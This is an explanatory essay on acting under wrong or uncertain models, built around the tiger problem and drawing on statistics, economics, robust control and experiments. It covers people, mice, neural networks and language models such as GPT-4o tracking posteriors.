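A planner finds a good policy for its model, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem believes that it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, when the true figure is 65%. After hearing two more roars on the left than on the right, it computes a posterior of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, so it opens the right-hand door, expecting a reward of 6.7. The correct posterior is 0.775, which makes the expected reward for opening that door −14.7.

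Suppose an agent believes its signal is 85% accurate when it is 65% accurate. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly and follows the best policy for its model. With a discount factor of 0.95, it expects a total discounted reward of 19.4 but gets −75.3 on average. It would get −20 by listening forever. The best policy for a 65% signal is to wait until one state has six more signals in its favor than the other, which would give −13.8. The opposite mistake does less damage. An agent that believes the signal is 65% accurate when it is 85% accurate waits for the same lead of six and gets −1.2 instead of 19.4.

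### Possibilities with probability zero

The overconfident agent meets the tiger in 22% of its games, though it expects to meet it in 3%. After 20 games it will usually have met the tiger four or five times. Under its own model, the chance of four or more meetings is about 0.3%. The agent still attributes every loss to bad luck, because its prior assigned a probability of 0 to a reliability of 65%, and a probability of 0 stays at 0 under Bayes' rule.

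A small positive prior probability on the true reliability would have been enough for the agent to learn it. Suppose the prior gave 1% to the true reliability of 65% and the rest to 85%. Whenever the agent opens a door, it finds out where the tiger was, and so which roars were correct. About 75 roars checked this way would typically raise the 1% to 99%.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving some probability to everything that is not logically impossible, and called this Cromwell's rule. Nobody can follow it completely with a model small enough to use. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, point out that even a seller who assumes a straight-line demand curve, with unknown slope and height, gives probability 0 to most possible demand curves.

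### Settling on the least bad model

If the truth is outside the prior, more data can still make the agent certain of something. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of models, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much richer families of models. The models that survive are those with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth,

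Σₒ *p*(*o*) log( *p*(*o*) / *m*(*o*) ),

where *p*(*o*) is the true probability of observation *o* and *m*(*o*) is the model's.

Suppose the agent thinks its hearing is either 85% reliable or worthless (50%), and tests it on a tiger whose location it knows. Its true reliability is still 65%. The divergence from the truth is 0.122 for the 85% model and 0.046 for the 50% model, so after 100 roars the odds are typically about 2,000 to 1 in favour of the 50% model. An agent that believes the 50% model never opens a door and gets −20. It does better than the agent that believed the 85% model, but only by luck, since the posterior favours the model that predicts best, regardless of the rewards.

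Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles. This can happen when two wrong models fit equally badly. Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that the gambler is more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong models. With more tosses, the model the gambler favours keeps changing.

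### Actions that hide the evidence

In Berk's setting, the data don't depend on anyone's actions. When an agent acts on a wrong model, its actions also affect what it observes. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that an agent whose action varies smoothly with its posterior can get stuck with a false belief even when its model is correct, and a wrong model adds new ways to fail.

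Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify the possible outcomes of misspecification for an agent that has two models and two actions and uses Thompson sampling. In the case they call self-confirming, each model predicts accurately as long as the agent takes the action that is best under that model. Suppose machine A wins 60% of the time and machine B 70%. One model puts the rates at 60% and 40%, the other at 20% and 70%. An agent that comes to favour the first model mostly plays A and wins 60% of those plays, as the model predicts. The model is wrong only about B, which the agent has almost stopped playing. The agent may therefore become certain of the first model and play A forever, averaging 0.1 fewer wins per pull than it would on B.

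Thompson sampling normally protects against this because it keeps trying any action the agent still thinks could be best. If the prior had included the true pair of rates, pulls of A could never have ruled that pair out in favour of the first model, so the agent would have kept going back to B.

In the self-defeating case, each model's advice produces evidence against that model. The seller that Fudenberg and colleagues describe is in this position. The profits are on a normalised scale:

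| Price | Profit under model 1 | Profit under model 2 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes model 1 charges the high price and earns −1.3 on average, which is closer to model 2's prediction than to model 1's. The seller's belief then shifts towards model 2, so the seller charges the low price and sees evidence for model 1.

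A seller who cares only about today's profit escapes the cycle. The middle price looks best to this seller whenever the probability of model 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75. That price is uninformative, like the one that traps the seller in Harrison and colleagues' model, so the seller stays there. A sufficiently patient seller thinks it worthwhile to find out which model is right, so it never settles for the middle price and goes on losing 1.3 instead of 0.3. Patience does harm here because the seller gives up profit to learn which model is right when both are wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues add that the seller need not notice this. With normally distributed noise, any run of profits is possible under its models, so a Bayesian never has to reject them, although someone who ran an ordinary statistical test might.

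*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines the resting points of learning with a wrong model. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data that this strategy produces. In one example, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. The instructor overlooks this and concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

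Suppose the instructor also dislikes lying, and each lie lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the performance's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The instructor should then praise the better half of performances. Under the paper's equilibrium formula, the instructor praises only the top 19%, believing that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and praise lowers it by 1.43. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that not every such equilibrium can last, because an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal under every belief that best fits the data it generates.

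### How much depends on the prior

As the agent listens for the tiger, the roars it hears soon outweigh its starting belief. But listening cannot correct a false belief about what happens after an action the agent never takes.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has a *universal prior* that gives positive probability to every computable environment, so it obeys Cromwell's rule about as well as any agent could. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that it can still behave arbitrarily badly. For any computable policy, however foolish, a universal prior can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. The other 0.01 is spread over all other environments. This prior can keep the agent on the foolish policy, because the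 agent expects almost no reward if it departs.

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01. The punishing environment looks just like the ordinary mixture to an agent that obeys, so the posterior on the punishing environment stays at 0.99. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They contrast it with pure prediction, where changing the universal prior changes the number of errors only by a constant.

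Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do it. An agent using it would ignore the threat in about one draw in 100 and soon learn whether it was real. If it was, the agent would earn nothing from then on. So exploration helps only if mistakes are survivable, and the agent's estimate of whether they are also depends on its prior.

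### Acting on several models at once

We can allow several priors instead of relying on one. Suppose the agent knows only that its hearing is either 65% or 85% reliable, and must decide once and for all how large a lead to wait for. Its *regret* is how far its total falls short of the best total that an agent with the right model could get.

| Lead at which it opens a door | Total if 85% reliable | Total if 65% reliable | Largest regret |
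|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.4 | −75.3 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 16.3 | −28.4 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 8.6 | −16.6 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 | −13.8 | 16.5 |
| 6 | −1.2 | −13.8 | 20.6 |

An agent that maximizes its worst case waits for a lead of six, which is only slightly better than five. An agent that minimizes regret waits for four, and a Bayesian who gives 90% to the higher reliability waits for three. The worst-case agent is well protected if the reliability is low, but gives up more than 20 if it is high. The Bayesian could do better by learning the reliability as it plays, which a fixed lead doesn't allow.

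*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the worst-case approach to MDPs. The designer chooses a set of plausible transition probabilities, such as all those close to the observed frequencies, and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return over the set. With an arbitrary set, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), and the best policy may need to be random and depend on the whole history. Designers therefore usually assume a *rectangular* set, in which the probabilities for each state and action can take their worst values independently of the rest. There is then an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

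Rectangular uncertainty sets make the analysis more pessimistic. Suppose a frog must make ten jumps, each with a success rate between 80% and 95%. If all ten rates can be 80% at once, its guaranteed chance of getting across is 11%. If the frog knows that at most three rates are below 95%, the guaranteed chance is 36%, but a rectangular set can't express that limit. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary.

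### Minimax regret and the least favourable prior

*How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) applies minimax regret to a version of Wald's problem. An experimenter compares two treatments whose average effects are unknown, pays for each unit of time the experiment runs, and then picks one treatment for everyone. Maximising the worst-case payoff would be useless here, because the experimenter would never experiment and would always keep the existing treatment.

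To minimise the largest regret, the experimenter divides the sample in proportion to the noise in each treatment's results, and stops when the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the time elapsed, reaches a fixed number. If the noise is 1 for both treatments and time costs 0.05 per unit, that number is 2.9. This rule takes about 40% fewer observations than a fixed-length trial of the same accuracy.

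The rule is also Bayes-optimal for the *least favourable* prior, the one that makes the experimenter's problem as hard as possible. In this example, under that prior, one treatment is better by exactly 0.81, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The posterior thresholds for stopping are then constant, as in Wald's test, and the experimenter stops when about 76% sure which treatment is better.

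So minimax regret still uses a prior, and which prior it uses depends on things that are not evidence. If sampling cost one-eighth as much, the assumed difference between the treatments would halve, although nobody had learned anything about them.

### Robust control

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted *robust control*, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model is somewhat wrong. Their decision-maker has one reference model, *p*, and imagines an opponent who may replace it with another, *q*, at a price that rises with the divergence between them. An action with reward *U*(*s*) is worth

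min over *q* of [ Σₛ *q*(*s*)*U*(*s*) + λ Σₛ *q*(*s*) log( *q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*) ) ].

A smaller λ penalizes the opponent less for distorting *p*, which makes the agent more cautious. The opponent's best choice multiplies each *p*(*s*) by e^(−*U*(*s*)/λ) and rescales. An agent with exponential risk aversion uses the same weighting, so fear of a wrong model and dislike of risk lead to the same actions here.

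An agent in the tiger problem has one move left and a posterior of 0.970. With λ = 50, it acts as though the chance of meeting the tiger were 0.22 instead of 0.03, so opening the door is worth −0.85, slightly better than listening. With λ = 40, the chance becomes 0.33 and opening is worth −4.65, so the agent listens for a third roar. If its hearing is really 65% reliable, opening after a lead of three still has an expected reward of −4.9, compared with −14.7 after a lead of two. This sort of caution only covers models fairly close to the reference model. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting λ by asking which alternatives would be hard to tell from the reference model with the available data. The 65% model would soon fail that test, since 75 checked roars are enough to tell the two apart.

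### Changing plans and refusing information

A worst-case agent can lose the time consistency that an ordinary Bayesian has. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider illustrated this in 2003 with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins $90 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, and must choose either red or black as a second winning colour.

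A bet on black or yellow wins on exactly 60 balls, for an expected $60. A bet on red or yellow may win on as few as 30, for an expected $30. A worst-case agent therefore plans to choose black. If it learns before choosing that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, so it switches to red.

An agent that foresees the switch knows that if it gets the information, it will end up holding red or yellow, which is worth $30 in the worst case instead of $60. It would therefore pay up to $30 not to get the information. Good's theorem, that free evidence never hurts a Bayesian, doesn't apply here because it assumes precise probabilities.

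Epstein and Schneider's *recursive multiple priors* restore consistency by enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular. In the urn, the enlarged set pairs every chance of yellow between 0 and 2/3 with every chance of black, given not yellow, between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers red from the start and never changes its mind. But the larger set includes an urn with no yellow or black balls, which the agent knows to be impossible. Adusumilli's experimenter doesn't need to add impossible priors to be consistent, because the set of all priors is already rectangular.

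### Robust POMDPs

When the state is hidden as well, "worst case" is ambiguous. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game between the agent and nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities. Nature may pick them once, as when a drone with a dented blade drifts with an unknown but fixed probability, or again at every step, as when wind keeps changing that probability. In an MDP with a rectangular set, the two assumptions give the same guaranteed value. In a POMDP they may not, because the agent's best policy uses memory, and an opponent who can choose again will exploit that. In one small example, the value is 66.7 if nature's choice is fixed and 65.5 if it isn't.

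The order of moves can matter far more. In another example, the agent can guarantee only 30 if nature sees its action before setting a probability, but 150 if nature has to choose first. A designer who wants a robust policy has to settle such details first, and Bovy and colleagues find that existing algorithms rely on different, unstated assumptions about them. They also prove that an optimal policy always exists for a finite horizon, but leave the infinite-horizon discounted case open.

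*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes how wrong the observation probabilities can be before a finished policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. For the tiger problem's two-roar rule, with the value of listening forever as the threshold, the limit is 0.10. An error that large lowers the reliability of listening from 85% to 75%, so a lead of two roars gives a posterior of exactly 0.90, where opening a door is worth no more than listening. The worst-case value can only fall as the permitted error grows, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. It handles problems with tens of thousands of states. This seems the most practical robust method when nobody can say in advance how wrong the model is, though it only evaluates a policy and doesn't improve it.

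### Should probabilities be sharp?

An agent that knows only that its hearing is between 65% and 85% reliable has, after a lead of two roars, a posterior anywhere from 0.775 to 0.970. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, that a rational agent can't leave it at that. He imagines two bets on some claim, offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
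- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so refusing both is foolish. An agent with a single probability *p* never refuses both, because A is worth taking when *p* is below 0.6 and B when *p* is above 0.4. An agent whose probability is spread from 0.1 to 0.8 might refuse both, since the expected value of A could be as low as −$5 and that of B as low as −$7.50. Elga considers rules that would forbid this and finds fault with each. For example, if refusing A obliges the agent to take B, then a past refusal changes what the agent should do now, even though it doesn't change what B pays.

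Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Jake Chandler argued the same year that Elga had justified only a slightly weaker version of his principle, which some imprecise theories satisfy. Bradley and Steele's reply seems right for a worst-case agent that knows both bets are coming. If it accepts A, it will accept B too, because adding B guarantees $5, while holding A alone risks an expected loss of $5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B and get nothing. Foreseeing this, it accepts both.

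Elga's bets are therefore weaker evidence against imprecise probabilities than the urn, where looking ahead itself causes the agent to pay to stay ignorant. A Bayesian with a single sharp probability never does that, but the sharp probability guarantees only that its choices are consistent with each other. The agent that was certain its hearing was 85% accurate chose consistently and still ended up with −75.3.

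## Do people, animals and AI systems act on their beliefs in this way?

An agent facing hidden uncertainty can fail by holding the wrong posterior or by choosing badly from the right one. A single choice is often not enough to tell which error occurred. In the tiger problem, someone who opens a door after one roar may wrongly believe there is a 97% chance that the tiger is behind the other door, or may correctly put the chance at 85% but underrate the penalty for a mistake. Experimenters can separate the two errors by asking for probabilities, or by designing tasks in which the errors lead to different choices.

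### Judging whether a regime has changed

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) gave 40 participants, recruited at the University of Chicago, a version of the plant operator's problem without the alarm. A computer drew ten balls, one at a time, starting from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. The participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix in each bin. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

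Their answers differed from Bayes' rule by 0.17 on average. They reacted mainly to the balls and gave too little weight to the chance of a switch and the mix in the bins, a pattern Massey and Wu call *system neglect*. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the bins are split 60/40 and the chance of a switch is 5%, the probability that a switch has happened should rise to 0.17. If the bins are split 90/10 and the chance of a switch is 20%, it should rise to 0.97. Someone who says 0.60 both times overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second.

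Massey and Wu fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights to the median answers. The weights imply that people answered as though the process had these properties:

| | True value | Value the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 3% |
| | 5% | 6% |
| | 10% | 7% |
| | 20% | 10% |
| How often a ball matches its bin's main colour | 60% | 67% |
| | 75% | 74% |
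| | 90% | 85% |

The participants adjusted too little for the differences between settings. The hypothesis concerns the relative size of the errors, and in this study underreaction was much more common. After a blue ball, people raised their probability too little in 11 of the 12 settings.

Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because when the correct answer is close to 1, most errors are too low. In a second study with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences whose correct final answer was about 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 in every setting. The students still gave answers that were too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones.

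Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students each stayed in one setting for 20 rounds and learned after each round when the switch had happened. They earned 14.7% less than someone using Bayes' rule would have. Their improvement relative to Bayes' rule was statistically clear in only three of the 12 settings, all with the most accurate balls. In those settings, the way of responding that would have worked best in one round usually worked well in the others, so the feedback was useful. In noisier settings, the best response to one round could do badly in the next.

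Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) found the same pattern when they repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. Activity in one brain network tracked people's stated belief that the regime had changed, and activity in another tracked the strength of the latest evidence. According to Li and colleagues, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) found a similar pattern when buyers and sellers set prices before a possible regime shift.

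A third study by Massey and Wu tested choices by having fifty students predict the colour of the next ball, with the same payment for every correct prediction. The best rule in every setting is to predict blue once the probability that the next ball will come from the blue bin passes 0.50. On average, the students first predicted blue when that probability was 0.11 in the most stable and noisy setting, and 0.90 in the most unstable and precise one. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the best rule.

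The students seem to have used very different thresholds, but their beliefs may explain most of the differences. A model in which people misjudge the probabilities as in the first study and choose with some randomness accounted for 97% of the variation in the students' predictions. The same choice model with correct probabilities accounted for 82%. Payoffs may affect choices less than they should. Massey and Wu cite a 1979 experiment by Barry and Pitz in which people behaved much the same when the payoffs changed, although the best threshold would have moved.

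### Learning odds that shift

Many experiments infer beliefs from choices by estimating a *learning rate*, which is how far a person moves their estimate toward each new outcome, as a fraction of the gap between the two. The rate should be higher when the regime switches often.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested 18 people who repeatedly chose between blue and green. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time but changed every 30 or 40 trials. People used higher learning rates in the volatile phase, and their average rates in both phases were close to those of a Bayesian learner. Behrens and colleagues report that this learner predicted 87% of people's choices, although its learning was not fitted to them. Models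 with one or two learning rates fitted to each person predicted 85% and 86%.

These results are stronger evidence about beliefs than about choices. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, a 2021 review, describes studies in which people and monkeys seem to add the probability of a reward to its size instead of multiplying the two. A 70% chance of 20 points has an expected value of 14, and a 30% chance of 50 points has an expected value of 15, but someone who divides the points by 100 and adds them to the probability gets 0.9 and 0.8, and picks the worse option. The task that Behrens and colleagues used can't reveal this error because the probabilities of blue and green sum to 1 and their rewards sum to 100, so adding with equal weights and multiplying always favour the same colour.

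Later studies conflict on whether people learn faster in volatile environments. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) found higher learning rates in a volatile environment than in a stable one, even when people switched between the two at random, and replicated the result with 51 people. In a foraging task, *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found that adolescents and adults learned more slowly in the volatile environment. But they also chose more randomly there, as an ideal learner would in that task.

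People have more trouble telling change from noise. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, had 70 people choose between two shapes, each of which led to a win and a loss. The sizes of the wins and losses varied either because their underlying average moved or because they scattered widely around a steady average. An ideal observer learns faster when the average moves and more slowly when there is more scatter. People learned faster when the average moved, but they did not reliably slow down when there was more scatter. When the average was fairly steady, more scatter made them learn faster, the opposite of what an ideal observer does.

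Pulcu and Browning reproduced this by limiting the ideal observer to a few coarse levels of volatility and noise, so that it sometimes mistook one for the other. On this account, people apply roughly the right rule to a poor estimate. The same confusion would make people overreact in stable, noisy settings. It can't fully explain system neglect, though, because Massey and Wu's participants could see the true figures on the screen.

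### Playing slot machines

Slot machines with fixed but unknown odds test whether people explore well. Without knowing a player's prior, though, an experimenter can't always tell a bad choice from an unusual belief. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, illustrate this with a game of ten plays on four machines. Two plays remain, and the record is:

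| Machine | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

A player who expects most machines to pay out often should try machine 1, even though this can look like reckless exploration. One who expects them to pay out rarely, perhaps one time in ten, should stay with machine 3. For priors in between, machine 2 is best. Machine 4 is never best.

Steyvers and colleagues had 451 people play games of 15 plays on four machines. They estimated the prior that best explained each person's choices, and tested whether a simpler rule fitted those choices better than optimal play. People differed clearly in which model described them and in the priors they seemed to hold. Some measures of their play were correlated with general intelligence.

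*Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013) compared several models of how people choose between slot machines. The best model combined a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets with a planning rule called *Knowledge Gradient*, which treats the next play as the last chance to learn. It predicted individual choices better than the optimal model did. People do learn from evidence and value information, but they seem to make an error of belief, because forgetting discards useful evidence if the odds are fixed, and an error of choice, because they plan only one step ahead for information.

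### Mice and rats

Animals can't state a probability, so researchers infer their beliefs from behaviour or from recordings of brain activity.

In *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment*, rats heard clicks from the left and the right. The side with more clicks changed at random, and the rats had to report which side it was at the end. Allowing for noise in their hearing, they discounted old clicks at close to the best rate, and they adjusted when the sides began to switch more or less often. But the evidence on animals is mixed, and *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) notes that some studies find higher learning rates in more volatile environments and others find lower ones. Fixed learning rates fitted its own animals well, as one would expect, since conditions in its experiments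 changed only after thousands of trials.

In 2017, Clara Starkweather and colleagues looked for signs of a belief in the brains of mice. They recorded from dopamine neurons, which fire more strongly when a reward is better than expected. An odour signalled that water might follow after about one to three seconds. In one version of the task, the water always came, so the longer the mouse waited, the more it should have expected water at any moment. The neurons responded less strongly when the water came later.

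In the other version, the water came in only 90% of trials. The hidden state is whether water is on its way, and the probability that it is starts at 0.90. If no water has come, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 0.82 by the time half of all the rewards would have arrived, and to 0.31 by the time 95% would have. Late water should therefore be more surprising, and the neurons responded more strongly to it. A model that learns from the animal's belief about the hidden state fits both results. This is good evidence that the mice tracked something like a posterior, but they had no decision to make about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on it well.

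Pietro Vertechi and colleagues tested both in a foraging task in 2020. A mouse can lick at one of two spouts, only one of which is active. Each lick at the active spout may give a reward, and may also make the other spout active. Suppose the chances of these are 40% and 10%. After a reward, the probability that the same spout is still active is 0.90. After one, two and three unrewarded licks in a row, it falls to 0.76, 0.59 and 0.42, so after the third the other spout is more likely to be active.

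A payout proves that the spout was active, so earlier outcomes are irrelevant. A mouse should give up after the same number of failures whether it has just had one reward or ten. A mouse that averaged its past rewards would stay longer after ten. Trained mice followed the first pattern, and so did people, who learned it more than ten times faster. When researchers switched off part of the mice's orbitofrontal cortex, the mice went back to a simpler strategy based directly on recent rewards.

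### Networks trained on many tasks

A neural network can learn to act like a Bayesian without being told to use Bayes' rule. Suppose a designer trains a network with memory on thousands of slot-machine games, drawing new odds for each game from a fixed distribution. The training objective is the average total reward per game, so a perfectly trained network would match the Bayes-optimal policy with that distribution as its prior.

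In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simple prediction and slot-machine tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal answer. The networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. Their internal states also matched closely enough that one agent's states could largely replace the other's, so the networks appear to have learned the right summary as well as the right actions. However, the tasks were small, and the test games came from the same distribution as the training games. Training does not select for good play in kinds of games that it never includes.

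In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for the posterior inside small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from processes with a few hidden states, without showing them the states. A posterior over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the possible posteriors form a fractal. A linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle reproduced that fractal.

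The networks also distinguished some beliefs that predict the same next symbol but differ about later ones. A network could have ignored that difference and still predicted the next symbol correctly, but a summary that is enough to act on has to preserve it. In a 2025 follow-up, Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and two colleagues found that a transformer with one layer can only approximate the belief, because it combines evidence from all earlier positions at once instead of updating step by step. In deeper transformers, later layers refine the approximation. All these networks only predict symbols, so the results are about tracking a posterior and don't cover using it to choose actions.

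### Language models

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models update their beliefs about a user as Bayes' rule requires. In each of several rounds, a model recommended one of a few flights and then learned which one the user preferred, which let it infer what the user cared about. The models' recommendations improved much less with each round than a Bayesian's did, and less than people's. The researchers then trained language models to imitate the Bayesian's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of recommendation.

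Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested how language models choose between slot machines in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). Most of the setups failed, often because the model settled on one machine too early and never went back to the best one. The only setup that explored satisfactorily used GPT-4, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the raw log of plays with a summary of how often it had played each machine and the average reward. With the standard prior, the counts and averages determine the posterior, so the model did better when the belief was tracked outside the model.

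*Belief-State Engine* explicitly separates updating beliefs from choosing actions. A separate program holds a POMDP model of the task, updates the posterior exactly after every observation, and gives the language model only the current probabilities and a fixed description of the task, not the history. The language model's instructions are to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

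The tiger experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran 40 games for each version. A game ends when a door opens. Each game seems to start with one roar, since the versions without the filter act immediately on a single roar. The last row is calculated for an agent that follows the instructions exactly, listening until it is more than 90% sure.

| What the model sees | Games won | Extra listens per game | Average discounted reward |
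|---|---|---|---|
| The latest roar | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| Its own belief, written in words | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| The exact posterior | 95% | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| *Exact rule, for comparison* | 97% | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The first two versions opened a door immediately in every game, when the correct belief is 0.85 and opening has an expected reward of −6.5. This was the wrong choice even if they tracked the posterior perfectly. The model with the exact posterior came close to the exact rule.

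The gain is less certain than the table suggests. With 40 games, the 95% interval for the third version's average reward runs from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero, contrary to the paper's text. In a second run of 25 games with the same prompt, the model won only 84% and averaged −9.2. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would have less than a 1% chance of losing four or more of 25 games, so the model probably opened some doors too early even when given the right posterior. The accompanying proof shows that such a model acts only on the belief, but the model could still choose badly.

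On a larger task, the filter gave no clear advantage. The model had to break into a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, using scans that were sometimes wrong. The version with the exact posterior averaged −2.8, the version with only the latest observation averaged −5.4, and the version that kept its belief in words averaged 7.9. The intervals overlap heavily. The experiments also left out QMDP and POMCP, so we can't tell from them whether a language model chooses better from a posterior than an ordinary planner does. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from the filter.
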